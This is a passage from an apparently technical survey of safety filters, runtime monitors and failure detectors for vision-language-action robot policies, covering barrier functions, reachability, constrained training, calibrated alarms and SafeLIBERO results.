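
Suppose that moving the hand forward at 0.1 m/s swings the forearm towards the glass at 0.06 m/s, and that the forearm is 5 mm from the glass. If the forearm may approach the glass at no more than 0.05 m/s at that distance, the hand may move forward at no more than about 0.083 m/s, however much clearance the gripper has. A filter that protects only the gripper would allow the full 0.1 m/s if the gripper has enough clearance.

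G_k is only a prediction. The simulated arm's controller may use a different joint motion from the one the pseudoinverse gives, so the forearm can move differently from what the program predicts. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, so the guarantee does not cover them even in theory.

### How the assumptions fail

The proof assumes a stationary hazard and five further conditions. Each of them fails to some degree on a robot that relies on cameras:

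- **Exact geometry and state.** In Agarwal's system, the median error in the estimated centre of a stationary hazard was 20.8 mm. At α = 10, an error of that size in the gap changes the permitted closing speed by about 0.2 m/s. For moving hazards, the position error was 48 to 50 mm, far more than the 5 mm in the example above. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name for the hazard, and the filter guarded another object. The barrier condition can then hold at every step while the arm hits the real hazard.
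- **Known dynamics.** The arm has to move as the program predicts, and G_k is an approximation. The barrier also contains nothing about the object in the gripper, so it cannot rule out a dropped dish.
- **A safe start.** If h is negative at the start, the same proof shows only that the overlap shrinks over time. The assumption can also fail in the middle of a run, when a person puts a glass against the wrist or the estimated position of the hazard jumps.
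- **A feasible program.** At every step, at least one command has to satisfy all five inequalities.
- **Continuous time.** The robot holds each command for 50 milliseconds. At 0.2 m/s, it covers half of a 2 cm gap before the filter can react. With α = 20 per second, one step could use up the whole gap. While the arm waits 177 milliseconds for the next action chunk, a hazard moving at 50 mm/s covers another 9 mm.

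The second assumption is especially hard to meet in manipulation. Most safety filters assume perfect observability, but a robot often does not know an object's mass or friction before lifting it, as Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*. They propose simulating the planned motion once with the most likely values, then repeating only the riskiest steps with many other values. They tried this on a simulated task in which one arm hands a box to another.

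Their filter accepts a plan if its risk score, averaged over the possible masses and frictions, stays below a limit at each of these steps. If the box would certainly slip for 5% of the plausible values and be secure for the rest, the average would be 0.05, which could pass, so the limit has to reflect how bad a slip would be.

### When no command is acceptable

Agarwal's program always has a solution while every h_k is non-negative. Keeping the arm still and the planes untilted is one solution, since each inequality then reduces to αh_k ≥ 0. Apart from numerical trouble in the solver, the program can fail only when some h_k is negative, meaning that the plane no longer separates that part of the arm from the estimated hazard. A glass caught between the wrist and the forearm could make it fail, because moving one away from the glass would push the other into it.

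Agarwal's fallback is the policy's original command, which takes over only after the filter has lost its safety margin, when an unfiltered command is most likely to do damage. A zero command would at least stop the arm from pushing further, although a moving hazard could still hit it. Johansson and colleagues switch to a safe fallback policy when their check fails, but their paper does not cover how to design that policy.

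### Spills and other hazards without a formula

A barrier like Agarwal's needs a formula for the distance to danger, and no one has a practical one for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. Once the spill is visible, it is too late to act, because the robot may have made it inevitable half a second earlier.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability deals with the second problem. An engineer specifies the failure states through a margin ℓ(s), which is negative when failure has already happened. The method then computes a value for every state:

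V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows s when the robot takes action a. V(s) is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the robot can reach in one step. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the worst margin along the best available future. If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. If V(s) is non-negative, at least one action leads to another state with a non-negative value, so the robot always has a way to stay safe. Choosing the best action at each step also gives the robot the backup controller that the barrier filter lacks.

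Computing V exactly is only practical for systems with few dimensions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces each part of the calculation with a learned approximation. A neural network called a world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies ℓ. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then approximates V inside the world model, so this stage needs no further spills on the real robot. Before each command, the filter predicts the next latent state. If V for that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the policy's command. Otherwise, it executes the backup action.

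In a simulated task, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected nothing until step 28, when they had fallen.

The approximation was good but not exact, even on a simple problem. Nakamura and colleagues simulated a car avoiding an obstacle, a problem for which they could calculate the true answer. An exact controller could avoid a collision from all 250 starting states they tested, and the learned backup controller did so from 240.

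They also tested the filter on a physical arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a weak policy on demonstrations with sealed bags, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled at least one sweet in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy. They counted only runs in which the robot grasped the bag, so any extra missed grasps caused by the filter would not appear in the figures.

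The guarantee depends on the training data. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations in which sweets were spilled. The same filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the network recognised that the bags looked similar but could not predict how the stiffer ones would move. They state that their implementation has no formal assurances, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

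### Constrained training

Developers can also write safety into the training objective. A constrained Markov decision process is a model of sequential decisions in which each step earns a reward and can also incur costs. Training looks for the policy that achieves

the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ b

where b is a budget. With several kinds of cost, each has its own budget.

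In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this to a simulated household robot that moves between rooms and picks up objects. One cost counts the objects that shift or turn by more than a threshold in a step, capped at two. The other is 1 whenever the robot hits something that could damage it. In an early version of the paper, they first stated a stricter requirement, that every run must satisfy the constraints. They explained that reinforcement learning cannot solve this problem directly and replaced the requirement with one on expected cost.

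They then attach an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each cost. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. When the policy exceeds the budget for a cost, the weight on that cost rises, and later policy updates put more emphasis on reducing it.

A bound on expected cost only loosely constrains any one episode. If 99 episodes have no cost and one has a cost of 100, the average is 1, the same as if every episode had a cost of 1. The bound limits how common unsafe episodes can be only if it is smaller than the minimum cost of an unsafe event. If every unsafe event has a cost of at least 1 and the expected cost is at most 0.1, no more than 10% of episodes can contain an unsafe event. If the bound is 1 or more, every episode could contain one.

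Zhang and colleagues set each budget at 20% of the cost that an earlier training method, FLaRe, reached on the same task. The budget therefore depends on how unsafe FLaRe was rather than on how much damage a household would accept. They report that, in simulated houses, their training improved safety by 83.58% on average compared with FLaRe and reduced the upper bound of unsafe behaviour to 1/35 of FLaRe's. The constraint limits only the average cost over the training scenes, so it would not prevent a rare episode with a very high cost, and it may not hold in a different kitchen.

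*ShieldVLA* (2026) attributes the violations that remain after constrained training to soft penalties on expected cost. Its training method learns a reachability value from images and switches between pursuing the task in safe regions and recovering near unsafe ones. The paper reports cumulative costs 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's across five benchmarks. *VLSA* argues more generally that this kind of training provides no explicit mechanism for enforcing a safety boundary while the robot runs.

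### Auditing a learned barrier during a run

Developers can also train a neural network to serve as the barrier. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, designed a test of whether such a barrier still holds on the robot in use. Their barrier B has the opposite sign to h, so higher values mean more danger. It has to meet three conditions:

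1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region.
3. On average, B does not rise from one step to the next.

Together these imply that the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the initial value of B. A run that starts at B = 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of leaving.

Developers can build the first two conditions into the network. The third depends on how the robot behaves, and a network trained on samples may violate it. A single counterexample disproves it. Cao and colleagues took a valid barrier for a simulated oscillator, added a disturbance to the system, and found a state where B was 0.1986 and its expected next value was 0.2032. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish this kind of search, called falsification, from verification, which tries to prove that no counterexample exists. On a robot with unknown dynamics, neither calculation is possible,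 so the monitor has to rely on data from the run itself.

The monitor works like a gambler betting that B will rise. It starts with a stake of M = 1. Before each step, it chooses a bet λ using only what it has already seen. If B then changes by δ, the stake becomes

new M = M × (1 + λδ)

The bet may not exceed 1/B, which keeps M from going negative. If B rises by 30% at each of nine steps, from 0.05 to 0.53, the largest permitted bet multiplies M by 1.3 each time, taking it from 1 to 10.6. With the same bet, a brief rise in B followed by an equal fall brings M back to 1. Cao and colleagues' preferred rule adjusts the bet to recent changes in B and stops betting while B has mostly been falling, so a long quiet period does not use up the stake.

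An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate becomes unreliable if someone repeats it at every step and acts on the first positive result, because each repetition adds another chance of error. The betting test avoids this problem. If the barrier is valid, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so no rule for when to quit can raise the expected stake above 1. If M reached 10 in more than 10% of runs, a gambler who quit at that moment would expect to finish with more than 1, which is impossible. The probability that M ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate, not the constant in the barrier filter. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the monitor checks M. Unlike a conformal threshold, the test needs no held-out runs for calibration.

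The bound covers alarms raised while the barrier is valid, and it applies to each episode separately. It does not limit missed events, and an alarm does not mean the robot is in danger. On the disturbed oscillator, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but no run left the safe region.

### What happened when the alarm stopped the robot

Cao and colleagues then connected the alarm to a protective stop on a simulated arm controlled by π0.5. The arm attempted three tasks from ten starting positions each, with six different faults, for a total of 180 faulty runs. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. The table shows how many of the 30 runs with each fault had each outcome:

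| Fault | Left the box, no stop | Left the box, with stop | Raised an alarm | Completed, no stop | Completed, with stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 12 | 2 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 15 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 24 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant push of 10 newtons | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
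| Constant push of 25 newtons | 20 | 7 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| **All faults** | **83** | **19** | **137** | **12** | **10** |

The stop lowered the share of unsafe runs from 46.11% (83 of 180) to 10.56%, while completion fell from 6.67% to 5.56%. The small drop in completion is misleading because the policy completed no tasks under five of the six faults, even without the stop. Under the sixth, a 10-newton push, the stop reduced completions from 12 to 10. The arm never left the box under that fault, so all 15 alarms stopped runs that would have stayed inside. Across all six faults, at least 54 of the 137 alarms stopped such runs, since only 83 runs would have left the box. An operator would see these stops as unnecessary, but they are not false alarms in the statistical sense, because the fault may well have invalidated the barrier. In 30 runs without a fault, the monitor raised no alarms.

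Cao and colleagues also weakened the guarantee to get this result. They set the false-alarm rate at 10%, which normally means raising an alarm when M reaches 10. In this experiment, their threshold started at about 3.7 and rose to 10 by the end of the run, which loosened the bound on false alarms to about 27%. With a constant threshold of 10, which keeps the bound at 10%, 22.22% of the faulty runs were still unsafe with the stop added.

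The monitor missed some exits because the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. Most of these exits happened when the 25-newton push was applied in the drawer task or when the commands in the bowl task were rotated by 137° or 180°. A direct check on the distance to the edge of the box could react sooner because it does not need to accumulate evidence.

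The monitor also had information that a real robot would lack. Its barrier took 134 numbers from the simulator as input, including the exact positions of the objects, and Cao and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each task. A robot with cameras would have to estimate the object positions. Errors in those estimates would change B from step to step, so the monitor could raise an alarm even when the arm was moving as intended.

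## Failure detectors tested on recorded runs

Most of the filters and monitors described so far need a model of the hazard. A failure detector instead checks the policy for signs that the task is about to fail, so developers can use it on tasks whose hazards nobody has specified. Its drawback is that it predicts task failure, which only partly overlaps with harm.

Developers usually test these detectors on recorded runs. They let the policy attempt a set of tasks, label each run as a success or failure, and then compute the detector's score at every step, so an alarm has no effect on the robot.

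### Four signals of a failing policy

Agia's detector, Sentinel, measures how much successive action chunks disagree where they overlap. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced this part of Sentinel in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* to compare it with their own detector. At each call, it samples 256 possible chunks, measures how far they differ as a group from the previous batch, and adds the result to a running total. This took 1.45 seconds per step, around 40 times as long as computing their own detector's score.

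Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, made the comparison cheap enough for real-time use by taking a single chunk from each call. They measure the mismatch between the predicted hand positions and divide it by how far the hand is due to move, because a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise motion than in a fast one. They then smooth the result:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest mismatch

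Smoothing prevents a single change of plan from raising an alarm, but it also delays detection. If the mismatch jumps to a higher level and stays there, the score takes seven policy calls to rise by half that amount.

How well this signal works depends on how the policy fails. A common measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. In two studies, versions of the chunk comparison scored 73% to 85% on runs of the policy π0-FAST but only 47% to 69% on runs of π0. A likely reason, given in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), is that π0 often repeats the same failed grasp, which keeps its chunks consistent, while π0-FAST more often swings the arm about.

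Another signal is how far the policy's current observations are from its training data. Seligmann and colleagues record the activations in the policy's last layer over its training data and compute their mean and covariance. During a run, they measure the Mahalanobis distance of the current activations, which is their distance from the mean relative to how much the training activations vary in that direction. Xu and colleagues train a network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into vectors that resemble random noise. The score is the squared length of the vector, which is unusually large for an unfamiliar observation. Neither method needs failed runs, but both assume that unfamiliar scenes lead to failure, and a capable policy can succeed in such scenes.

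A probe is a small network that predicts failure from the policy's hidden states (its internal activations). In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one on successful and failed runs from several tasks. They had noticed that the hidden states of failing runs gather in the same region even when the tasks differ, which suggested that one probe could work for many tasks. The probe adds less than a millisecond per call. However, training it requires people to collect and label failures, and because it reads the policy's own features, it may miss the same problems the policy misses.

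Sentinel's other half uses a vision-language model to check whether the video shows progress. Seligmann and colleagues say that their detector, which combines chunk disagreement with feature distance, can overlook a robot that confidently stops early or ignores its instruction. A vision-language model might catch these failures because it can interpret the task, but Ma and colleagues point out that such models generally recognise a failure only once it is visible, and that querying them at every step takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues left the vision-language model out of their tests to keep detection close to real time, so their results for Sentinel cover only the chunk comparison.

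### From a score to an alarm

A score becomes a detector when someone chooses the threshold for an alarm. Most of these studies use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from successful runs that played no part in training the score. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give the simplest version:

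1. Collect *n* successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose a false-alarm target α.
3. Sort the highest scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new run, raise an alarm as soon as the score rises above that value.

With 50 successful runs and a 10% target, *k* is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. The threshold is the 46th smallest maximum, so four calibration runs lie above it. The maximum of a new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. As with Cao and colleagues' betting test, checking the score at every step does not weaken the bound, in this case because the threshold is based on the maximum over the whole run. With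 fewer than nine successful runs, a 10% target has no finite threshold because *k* is larger than the number of runs.

Xu et al. and Gu et al. use a threshold that changes over time. At each moment, it equals the average score of the successful calibration runs plus a margin, chosen so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α. This can catch a score that is unusually high three seconds into a task but would be normal at ten seconds. Seligmann et al. use a constant threshold because their episodes vary too much in length for a given moment to correspond to the same stage of the task.

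The guarantee covers new successful runs from the same conditions as the calibration runs, but it gives no bound on missed failures. A detector that assigned each run a random number would also satisfy the guarantee while catching only about 10% of failures.

"Successful" here means the robot completed the task. If the arm puts the dish away but knocks over a glass, the run counts as a success during calibration and helps set the normal range. After calibration, an alarm on such a run counts as a false alarm. Peng and colleagues' audit showed that such runs are not rare.

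The bound is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With any one set of 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%, and about 43% of such sets give a rate above 10%. Podolinsky and colleagues checked conformal thresholds on 14 divisions of a simulated dataset. On tasks that the detector had seen in training, the false-alarm rate stayed within the target in 57% to 71% of the divisions. This is roughly what the guarantee promises, although they present it as a weakness of the method. On unseen tasks, the guarantee broke down because a new task violates the assumption of unchanged conditions, and the rate stayed within the target in at most 21% of the divisions.

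They propose a stricter procedure that also uses failed runs. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration data give strong evidence that the false-alarm rate is below one target and that the share of failures caught in time is above another. Both targets are then met with at least 90% probability under the calibration conditions. The procedure returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 divisions because none passed. In all the others, both targets were met on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of these divisions and the detection target in 57% to 90%.

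That is much better than the ordinary threshold, although the percentages exclude the divisions where the procedure produced no result, which were presumably harder. Each calibration set also contained 92 to 120 failed runs. That many failures are easy to produce in simulation but would be expensive with real crockery.

### Two detectors from 2025

Xu and colleagues tested whether a detector can work without examples of failure. Their system, FAIL-Detect, combines a score learned from successful demonstrations with the time-varying threshold. They compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, each under normal conditions and with the camera shifted up by 10 cm during the run. They also tested two tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, on a physical two-armed robot. The physical tests had about 50 runs per condition, compared with 2,000 in simulation.

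They report a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures use whichever score did best in each setting, but a developer would have to choose one before seeing the results. Their noise-based score was the most consistent, reaching the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons. Sentinel's chunk comparison reached the top three in 9, but in nearly all settings its average alarm came after a successful run would have finished, when a timer would be almost as useful.

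The thresholds still worked after the camera shift in simulation, but not after the changes on the physical robot. When the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, most scores exceeded the old threshold even in successful runs, and some detectors flagged almost every run. Recalibrating on successes from the new setting helped, but each change requires a new set of successful runs. Xu and colleagues note that the successful runs in these settings were often slow or jerky and suggest that some perhaps should have counted as failures.

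Gu and colleagues tested whether the SAFE probe can detect failures on tasks it wasn't trained on. They used three policies in simulation and held out some tasks from the probe's training, such as three of the ten in the LIBERO-10 benchmark. One version of the probe averaged a ROC-AUC of 81% on seen tasks and 78% on unseen ones across four combinations of policy and benchmark. The best alternative, which compares hidden states with stored examples, averaged 81% and 74%. The probe's advantage was therefore almost entirely on unseen tasks, but its threshold has no guarantee on those tasks because Gu and colleagues calibrated it on seen ones.

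SAFE was also tested on a physical arm with 13 tasks, three of them held out at a time, and one of its two versions again came first. Each task had 30 successful runs and 30 failed ones. This even split is an efficient way to compare detectors, but a robot that someone would want to use rarely fails in half of its runs.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

These ROC-AUC figures use the highest score in each run, so an alarm counts as a correct detection even if it comes after a glass has fallen. Gu and colleagues marked when failures began and compared those times with the average alarm time, but the average can be early even if many individual alarms are late.

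Ma and colleagues went through 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went off course. They argue that SAFE learns from misleading labels because it treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the first seconds, when nothing has gone wrong. Their detector, FailureSpot, treats steps before the onset of failure as normal and those after it as failing. To save labour, they first train it on rough signals from the action chunks, then add exact labels for 15% of the runs on the training tasks, choosing the runs where the detector is least certain.

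Training used three tasks and left seven unseen. For π0, FailureSpot raised the per-step ROC-AUC from SAFE's 83% to 95% on seen tasks and from 77% to 91% on unseen ones. For OpenVLA, an older policy that outputs one command at a time, it raised the score from 64% to 75% on seen tasks but did not improve it on unseen ones (68% for SAFE, 67% for FailureSpot). A high per-step score doesn't guarantee advance warning, because a detector that reacts one second into a ten-second failure still classifies nine of those seconds correctly.

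Podolinsky and colleagues chose nearly the opposite labels for their probe, VLA-TuG. They mark all steps up to the onset as failing and discard the later ones, so that the probe learns what comes before a failure. They also count a detection only if the alarm comes at or before the onset. Their score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms at the start of runs would score 20%. The table gives percentage scores on seen / unseen tasks for their probe, a version of SAFE and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. GR00T is a VLA policy from NVIDIA.

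| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 / 47.9 | 75.5 / 34.9 | 85.7 / 40.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 / 47.4 | 74.1 / 51.2 | 70.7 / 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 / 40.2 | 64.6 / 40.4 | 69.6 / 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0 / 47.0 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 64.4 / 22.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 / 39.0 | 62.5 / 30.1 | 71.2 / 15.9 |
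| Physical robot, new task | 47.6 / 25.8 | 44.5 / 25.1 | 43.0 / 19.6 |

Every detector loses much of its early warning on unseen tasks. The distance-based detector often does best on seen tasks but then performs no better than guessing, or worse, on new skills. On the physical robot, even the best result for an unseen task is only about six points above random alarms. Those figures are noisy because each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes, but they give little reason to rely on early warnings in a new task.

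FailureSpot mostly scored below SAFE on unseen tasks in this comparison. The result doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' own figures, because Podolinsky and colleagues had to rebuild FailureSpot from its description, and its training suits recognising a failure already under way. It shows that a detector that locates failures well can still be poor at anticipating them.

The early-detection score counts an alarm at the exact moment of the mistake as on time, although the robot still needs time to stop. Gemini, a general-purpose vision-language model, marked when each mistake began in the video, so any errors in its timing affect the scores. The marked time is when the task failure starts, and damage may occur earlier, later or not at all.

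### Changes in the scene and the instruction

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a SAFE-style probe for changed conditions. They added distracting objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the policy again, and included the new runs in the probe's training and calibration data. They then tested the probe on stronger changes, including clutter, different lighting and unfamiliar objects. They don't report results for seen and unseen tasks separately.

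On a physical arm, their version of ROC-AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. These values cover only the part of the curve that a fixed set of thresholds reached, so they aren't comparable with the percentages above, and a value below 0.5 doesn't mean the detector did worse than guessing.

The results on their other measure, F1, are less encouraging. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures detected, with 1 as a perfect score. For π0 on the physical arm, SAFECAST raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. Even at the loosest threshold they tried, SAFECAST reached only 0.67. For π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for an alarm on every run. Constant alarms score well because failures were so common, at about 58% of the π0 test runs.

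More variety in the added runs did not always improve detection. When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled all their visual and language changes, detection was generally worse than with only distracting objects and rewordings. They acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. A developer who uses it still has to guess which changes the robot will encounter.

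### Telling kinds of failure apart

VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp, a wrong object or no progress, because a useful response to an alarm depends on what is going wrong. A robot that has stalled can wait for help, but one that is losing its grip on a dish should probably lower it.

Podolinsky and colleagues measure this with balanced accuracy, the share of correct predictions for each kind, averaged across the kinds. In simulation, the probe improved on always guessing the most common kind by up to 149% on seen tasks and 79% on unseen ones. These gains are relative to a low baseline. If all ten kinds occur in the test runs, always guessing the same one scores 10%, so the probe would score about 25% on seen tasks and 18% on unseen ones at best. On the physical robot, the relative gains were 171% on seen tasks and 8% on unseen ones. Podolinsky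 and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the probe's top three guesses, which is more realistic than relying on the first.

The labels also show that task failure and harm are only loosely related. Only one of the ten kinds of failure, which covers knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object, describes an unsafe event of the sort discussed so far. It made up 9% to 18% of failures, depending on the policy and dataset. In the largest simulated dataset, 37% of failures involved the wrong object and 14% were stalls or loops. Some of those runs may also have caused damage, but each run has only one label, so the totals don't show whether any did.

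### How many alarms are right

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how often the policy fails. Let π be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures detected, and *f* the share of successful runs with a false alarm. Then

share of alarms that are right = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose 5% of runs fail, and the detector catches 80% of them but also raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. Of 1,000 runs, 50 fail and 950 succeed. The detector raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30% of its alarms are correct (40 / 135). On a test set in which half the runs fail, like the one Gu and colleagues collected on their physical arm, about 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

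If every alarm ends the run, the robot is stopped on 95 tasks it would have completed and 40 it would have failed. If the failures had the same mix as in Podolinsky and colleagues' data, and the detector caught every kind equally well, only four to seven of those 40 would mainly involve a displaced or dropped object. Whether stopping at every alarm is worthwhile depends on what the objects are and on the consequences of a stop.

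Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the minimum share of correct alarms that their two targets guarantee, which ranged from 58% to 71%. About 58% of the runs in the dataset used for these figures failed, so raising an alarm on every run would do as well as the lowest guarantee. If only 5% of runs failed, the targets that gave 71% would guarantee that about 9% of alarms were correct.

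ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of runs that fail, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but does not show how many false alarms an operator would have to dismiss. Seligmann and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct alarms over different detection rates. A guessing detector scores about the failure share, so scores are hard to compare between sets of runs with different failure shares. Over six physical tasks with around 80 runs each, VLA-FAIL scored 0.86 to 1.00 on one policy and 0.63 to 0.96 on another. Part of that difference could come from how often each policy failed.

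### What would have happened after the alarm

A recorded run can show, for example, that an alarm came two seconds before a glass fell, but not whether stopping the robot would have saved the glass. The arm may already have been leaning on it, or stopping might have left a dish hanging half off a shelf. Replay tests of written laboratory rules have the same limit.

Some runs also recover without help. Ma and colleagues labelled these separately, marking when the robot went off course and when it returned to normal before completing the task. An alarm between those two points counts as correct under their per-step measure, but if it had stopped the robot, a run that went on to succeed would have failed.

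Podolinsky and colleagues used their probe to trigger corrections in a few demonstrations. In one simulated run, the policy was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. The alarm paused the policy, a hand-written rule nudged the gripper towards the correct side, and the policy then finished the task. On a physical arm, a similar correction helped the gripper pick up a toy mushroom that it would probably have missed. The researchers call the demonstrations a proof of concept and did not measure how often corrections work or how often they disrupt a run that was going well.

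A correction also puts the arm in a position the policy might never have reached on its own. The scores after that point may differ from those in any recorded run, so the guarantee for a threshold set on uninterrupted successes no longer holds. Measuring the effect of an alarm on unsafe events therefore requires new runs in which the alarm changes what the robot does.

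## Simulated comparisons with the filter on and off

Researchers measure a filter's effect by running one policy through the same episodes with the filter on and off. Simulation makes this practical because the simulator can recreate a starting scene thousands of times without breaking anything. Most of these comparisons use SafeLIBERO, a set of scenes published in *VLSA*. It takes 16 tasks from LIBERO, where the arm rarely bumps into anything, and adds an everyday object as a hazard. At Level I the hazard stands near the target object, and at Level II it blocks the arm's path. Each of the 32 resulting scenes has 50 episodes with different object positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

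The scenes form four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. An episode lasts at most 300 control steps (15 seconds), or 550 in the Long suite, where the robot has to complete several subgoals. A collision does not end the episode, so the robot can hit the hazard and still succeed. Each study reports up to three results: the collision rate, the success rate and the safe-success rate. The released code uses the 1 mm displacement test to count collisions.

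### AEGIS, the first filter on these scenes

Agarwal extended AEGIS, the filter published with SafeLIBERO. AEGIS guards only the gripper, and only against the single object that a vision-language model selects as most likely to obstruct the robot. It never updates its estimate of that object's position.

*VLSA* reports results for π0.5 both with the robot's hand free to move and rotate and with it able to move but not rotate. With rotation allowed, the AEGIS filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Without rotation, it raised the collision-free share from 18.7% to 77.9% and success from 50.9% to 68.1%. The *VLSA* project page leads with the results without rotation. Forbidding rotation had already weakened the policy, especially in the Long suite, where success without the filter fell from 54.3% to 35.8%. About 7 of the 17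 percentage points gained in success without rotation therefore come from the lower starting point.

*VLSA* does not report safe-success, but its other two rates give bounds for it. With full motion, safe-success was at most 17.1% without the filter and at least 36.4% with AEGIS, so it at least doubled.

*VLSA* explains that a filter makes a policy more successful because the unfiltered arm often knocks over the hazard, which then hides the target object. This explanation fits the single-scene results for the Object suite without rotation in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026). In one Level I scene, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of episodes alone and 92% with AEGIS. In another, its success rate rose from 0% to 74%. These two scenes account for three-quarters of the suite's gain in success, and in one of the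 other six scenes, success fell slightly.

English and colleagues build their own constraint into the process that generates the action chunk. Averaged over the same eight scenes, their method avoided collisions in 84% of episodes, compared with 75% for AEGIS, and succeeded in 86%, compared with 80%. Its episodes were also about 50% longer. In some scenes they averaged more than 300 steps, the limit for AEGIS, so the method evidently had more time to finish.

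With AEGIS on, collisions still occurred in 31.1% of episodes with full motion. *VLSA* attributes most of them to perception errors: the model identified the wrong object, the detector put the object in the wrong place, or the depth-data clean-up, which discards the farthest fifth of the points, made the hazard appear too small. Other collisions happened because AEGIS does not guard the rest of the arm.

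### Six hazard motions

Agarwal's extension of AEGIS follows a moving hazard with optical flow, which estimates motion from how small patches of the image shift between frames. Every five control steps, it moves the centre of the hazard's ellipsoid without changing its shape.

To test this, Agarwal reused SafeLIBERO scenes with the hazard either stationary or moving at 50 mm/s in one of five patterns. Each of the six conditions has 624 episodes, with 48 starting states in each of 13 scenes. The table gives percentages for the policy alone, then with the filter.

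| Hazard motion | Collision | Task success | Safe-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49 → 21.15 | 53.53 → 60.26 | 14.74 → 52.40 |
| Circles with a 25 mm radius | 78.85 → 33.65 | 66.03 → 66.83 | 18.59 → 48.72 |
| Moves 50 mm and stops | 72.76 → 25.32 | 56.41 → 55.29 | 23.88 → 44.07 |
| Moves 150 mm and stops | 53.04 → 24.52 | 65.38 → 58.49 | 39.58 → 49.04 |
| Moves 300 mm and stops | 45.99 → 22.44 | 67.63 → 64.58 | 42.15 → 56.41 |
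| Shuttles over 300 mm | 59.62 → 36.54 | 68.59 → 62.82 | 37.18 → 51.92 |
| **Mean** | **65.62 → 27.27** | **62.93 → 61.38** | **29.35 → 50.43** |

The unfiltered policy collided less when the hazard moved further in one direction, probably because the hazard left the arm's path. The shuttling hazard kept coming back and caused the most collisions with the filter on.

The filter barely changed mean task success, but it raised success by 6.7 points when the hazard stood still and lowered it by 6.9 points when the hazard moved 150 mm.

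### Neither different nor equivalent

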